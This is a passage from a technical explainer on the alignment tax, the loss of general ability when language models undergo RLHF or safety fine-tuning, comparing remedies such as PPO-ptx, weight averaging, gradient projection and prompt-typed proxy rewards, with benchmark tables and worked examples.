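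The constant γ, which sets the strength of the new term, was 27.8. For every response the policy wrote, the researchers also trained it on eight random passages, or about 2 million over the full run. With four passages per response, the model often got worse at predicting the original text as training went on. With 32, early results with labellers looked better, but training took several times as long.

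The table shows the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | GPT-3, with examples | PPO, with examples | PPO-ptx, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

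Without examples in the prompt, mixing in the original text recovered 78 per cent of the loss on SQuADv2 and 69 per cent in translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It recovered only 15 per cent of the loss on DROP. But with examples, PPO-ptx came within 2 points of GPT-3 on DROP, so most of the remaining loss there was probably due to answer format. Translation is a more convincing case of lasting damage, because PPO-ptx was still 3 points behind GPT-3 with examples.

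In the smaller models, the original text helped on SQuADv2 only when the prompt included examples. At 1.3 billion parameters, it made no real difference without examples (45.4 against 45.5), but with them it raised the score from 48.1 to 58.3, close to GPT-3's 58.9. The 6-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. A developer who tested these models only without examples would have concluded that the method didn't work on SQuADv2.

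Labellers liked PPO-ptx about as much as plain PPO, but it seems to have been somewhat less truthful. On the automatic version of TruthfulQA, the largest PPO-ptx model gave fewer true and informative answers than plain PPO with the standard opening (69 against 75 per cent). It gave more when the request to be careful replaced the standard questions (49 against 38 per cent). The automatic judges were unreliable for these models, so it is uncertain how much truthfulness was lost.

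### Why a stronger KL penalty didn't work

Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from changing. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the original text, and penalised changes from GPT-3 itself. Even when they raised β from 0.02 to 2, the SQuADv2 and DROP scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. With the original text, any γ of 20 or more recovered both scores at that model size, and the reward fell much less.

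The likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts. When a customer asks for a story and GPT-3 would have replied with more requests, the penalty discourages the change that OpenAI wanted. But hardly any customers wrote in French, so the policy could get worse at French without incurring much penalty. Training on the original text, by contrast, leaves the policy free to change how it answers customers while protecting its predictions on everything else.

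### Averaging the weights

Lin and colleagues, who watched OpenLLaMA-3B lose ability over ten rounds of training, found a remedy that needs no further training. They took the model's weights from before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ), and averaged them:

θ_average = α × θ + (1 − α) × θ₀

Suppose RLHF changed one weight from 0.50 to 0.80. Averaging the two values with α at 0.2 gives 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.56, so the model keeps a fifth of the change. Lin and colleagues recommend this value of α and report that it reduced the alignment tax without reducing the reward.

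The researchers suggest that a model could keep all of the benefit with only a fifth of the change because the two versions rely on partly different features of the text. Each feature sometimes fails, and an average that draws on more of them is less likely to have them all fail together. They derive this explanation for a much simpler model. Averaging helps most when the two tasks are similar. It should therefore work best in the lower layers of a network, which handle basic matters such as word meanings that are useful for both translation and conversation.

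To test this, they divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the lowest block improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. They then developed a layer-wise version that gives each block its own α while keeping the mean fixed. With a mean of 0.2, for example, the three values might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. They searched for the values that maximized the likelihood of about 2,000 high-reward responses from the RLHF model. Using six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results than three, probably because the extra values led to overfitting.

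The layer-wise version also helped two public models that other developers had trained with DPO, though the gains were small:

| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% → 9.3% | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% → 11.5% | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

On OpenLLaMA-3B, simple averaging gave a better trade-off between reward and lost ability than nearly all of the alternatives. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Averaging also did better than stronger KL penalties under PPO.

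The comparison with original training text was closer. Adding up to four times as much of this text as RLHF data gave better results than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse results on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues think the added text was too small a part of the original 1.2 trillion tokens to cover every ability. OpenAI's PPO-ptx used eight passages of original text per response and gave them extra weight, so this experiment didn't test PPO-ptx itself.

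Averaging can't be expected to restore ability that the model lost during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because the earlier weights come from a model that has already been through that stage.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Averaging shrinks every change by the same proportion, at least within a block, whether or not the change did any damage. Sun and colleagues, who treat the alignment tax as a form of forgetting, try to remove only the part of each change that conflicts with other abilities. Their method is called orthogonal gradient projection. It uses gradients, which are lists of numbers that show how a small change to each parameter would affect a loss. The method works as follows:

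1. Choose a small set of examples for each ability to protect. The main experiments used one set for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with up to 200 examples each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each set, and convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the safety loss, g, as in ordinary training.
4. Subtract the part of g that lies along each protected direction u, which leaves g − Σ(g · u)u.
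5. Update the model with what remains. Recompute the protected directions every few steps, because they change as the model does.

For example, a model with two parameters might have a protected direction of (0.6, 0.8) and a safety gradient of (2, 1). The overlap is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the protected direction. A small enough step along it changes the safety loss but has almost no effect on the protected ability.

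This holds only for small steps, and only for losses on the chosen examples. When Sun and colleagues protected helpfulness alone, the model scored 1.9 per cent on SimpleQA's factual questions, and when they protected truthfulness alone, it scored 3.2 per cent. When they computed the protected directions only once, it scored 1.5 per cent, about the same as with no protection.

In the main experiment, they trained models on 10,000 safety examples, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

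| Method | Resisting harmful requests (StrongReject) | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Safety training alone | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| With weight averaging | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
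| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Projection kept the safety gains and nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions, but broad knowledge fell slightly further than with safety training alone. Weight averaging lost much of the safety gain, which conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding that it did not reduce reward. Resisting harmful requests may depend more on the full change in weights than general helpfulness does.

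Results for Llama 3.1 8B were less clear-cut. Safety training lowered its instruction-following score from 67.3 to 43.3. Projection brought the score back up to 57.7 and averaging brought it to 62.1, but projection kept far more of the safety gain.

Sun and colleagues also report a gain of 42.7 per cent for Qwen with projection, compared with 34.0 per cent without it. The gain is the average percentage change across ten tests, so it gives great weight to tests on which the model started with a low score. One safety test, on which Qwen rose from 16.0 to 63.6, accounts for about 30 of the 42.7 points, so the individual scores are a better guide than the average.

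Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on its own, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data mixed in. The general data was 10,000 examples from a public set of AI-rated responses rather than original training text, so this too does not test PPO-ptx. Sun and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and did not try projection with PPO.

### Different rewards for different prompts

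Some of the alignment tax may come from rewarding the wrong thing. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replaced the reward model with simple formulas. For an open-ended prompt, such as how to make a good first impression, the reward was:

length × lack of repetition × relevance to the prompt

For a closed-ended prompt, such as how many films there are in the *Fast and Furious* series, length no longer counted. The reward was instead:

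lack of repetition × similarity to a reference answer

GPT-4 sorted the prompts into the two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83 per cent of the decisions they sampled. They then trained a model with PPO on each reward. They measured the alignment tax on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks, and used an AI judge to compare each model's answers to general prompts with reference answers.

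| Reward | Win rate with the AI judge | Score on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Separate formulas for the two types | 37.2% | 34.9 |
| Separate formulas, types assigned at random | 34.8% | 28.4 |
| Open-ended formula for every prompt | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Length alone | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| A strong reward model, StarlingRM-34B | 44.0% | 17.3 |

Using separate formulas prevented any loss of ability on this test, but the model won fewer comparisons than it did with the strong reward model. Random assignment used the same two formulas and still lost 6.5 points, so the sorting itself mattered.

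The loss of ability in this experiment may come mostly from longer answers. As with DROP, scores on these language tasks depend on overlap with a reference answer, so long answers score badly even when they are right. If so, the method would be an inexpensive way to prevent a change in answer style, but the result would be weaker evidence that it protects knowledge. The method also needs a reference answer for every closed-ended prompt.

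### Do models forget less under reinforcement learning?

Recent experiments suggest that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at the same score on the new task. As the model improved on the new task, its scores on unrelated tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it improved only by getting worse on those tests.

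Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They demonstrated this with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. The network output a digit, and any even digit counted as "even". Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network initially gives a 60 per cent probability to "4", 20 per cent to "8" and 20 per cent to odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it can settle at 75 per cent "4" and 25 per cent "8", a KL divergence of only 0.22 from the start. If the demonstrations label every even digit "8", supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards 100 per cent "8", where the divergence is 1.61.

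KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71 per cent in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels that would change it least, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the answers the model trains on, not from the algorithm.

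Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their tests, so the penalty can't be the main protection. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused substantial forgetting. The model forgot much less when it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, which needs new answers at every step.

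Two papers add possible mechanisms. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple model, that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if the model also learns their style. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

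InstructGPT seems to contradict all this, because reinforcement learning probably caused most of its loss. Several differences might explain the conflict:

- Shenfeld and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, rewarded an answer only for being correct. Once every answer is correct, there is nothing more to gain. A reward model can always give a higher score to a slightly different answer, so the policy has a reason to keep changing.
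- Both teams started from models that already followed instructions. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning began from GPT-3 after only two passes through the demonstrations, so it had more of its behaviour left to change.
- Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that were equally good at the new task. Labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model, so that comparison was between a large improvement and a smaller one.
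- InstructGPT lost most on translation and reading comprehension, which neither team used to measure forgetting.

These differences don't fully explain the failed KL experiment. If divergence on the new task determined forgetting, a hundredfold increase in the penalty should have prevented nearly all of it, but performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. Divergence probably predicts forgetting well for narrow tasks with a clear right answer, but less well for training on human preferences. Nobody seems to have repeated these comparisons with a reward model trained on labellers' choices.

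### What each method needs

Every method here requires access to the model's weights, but their other requirements differ considerably:

| Method | Data needed | Extra computing | When a developer can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-ptx | The original training text | About twice the training time | During reinforcement learning |
| Weight averaging | None; the layer-wise version needs about 2,000 responses | Almost none | After training, with both sets of weights |
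| Gradient projection | 100 to 200 examples per protected ability | About 60 per cent more time in the SFT test | During SFT or DPO |
| Rewards by prompt type | Prompt labels and reference answers | Little | During reinforcement learning |
| Training on the model's own new answers | Prompts and a way to check the answers | Writing new answers, at least once per pass | During SFT or reinforcement learning |

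PPO-ptx is mainly an option for the company that trained the base model, because most developers don't publish their training text. Someone adapting an open model could use the model's own answers instead. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on a series of tasks lost an average of 13.9 points on the earlier ones. Mixing in its own answers to some of the earlier tasks' prompts, equal to 10 per cent of the data, reduced the loss to 0.7 points. But this protects tasks the developer has prompts for, and a base model has many abilities that nobody has listed.

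The open recipes for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 use DPO, which doesn't require the original text. Whether DPO limits forgetting may depend on where the compared answers come from. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a related method, on a fixed set of answers from outside the model, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Comparing the model's own recent answers should cause less forgetting. Chen and colleagues describe fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers as a typical first step when developers have no human labels, but their results suggest that the model should keep generating new answers.

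Averaging is the easiest method to try, since it takes minutes and a developer can discard the result if it is worse. Customers who only rent a model can't use any of these methods, but they can put worked examples in the prompt. This recovers ability that training has hidden but not removed.
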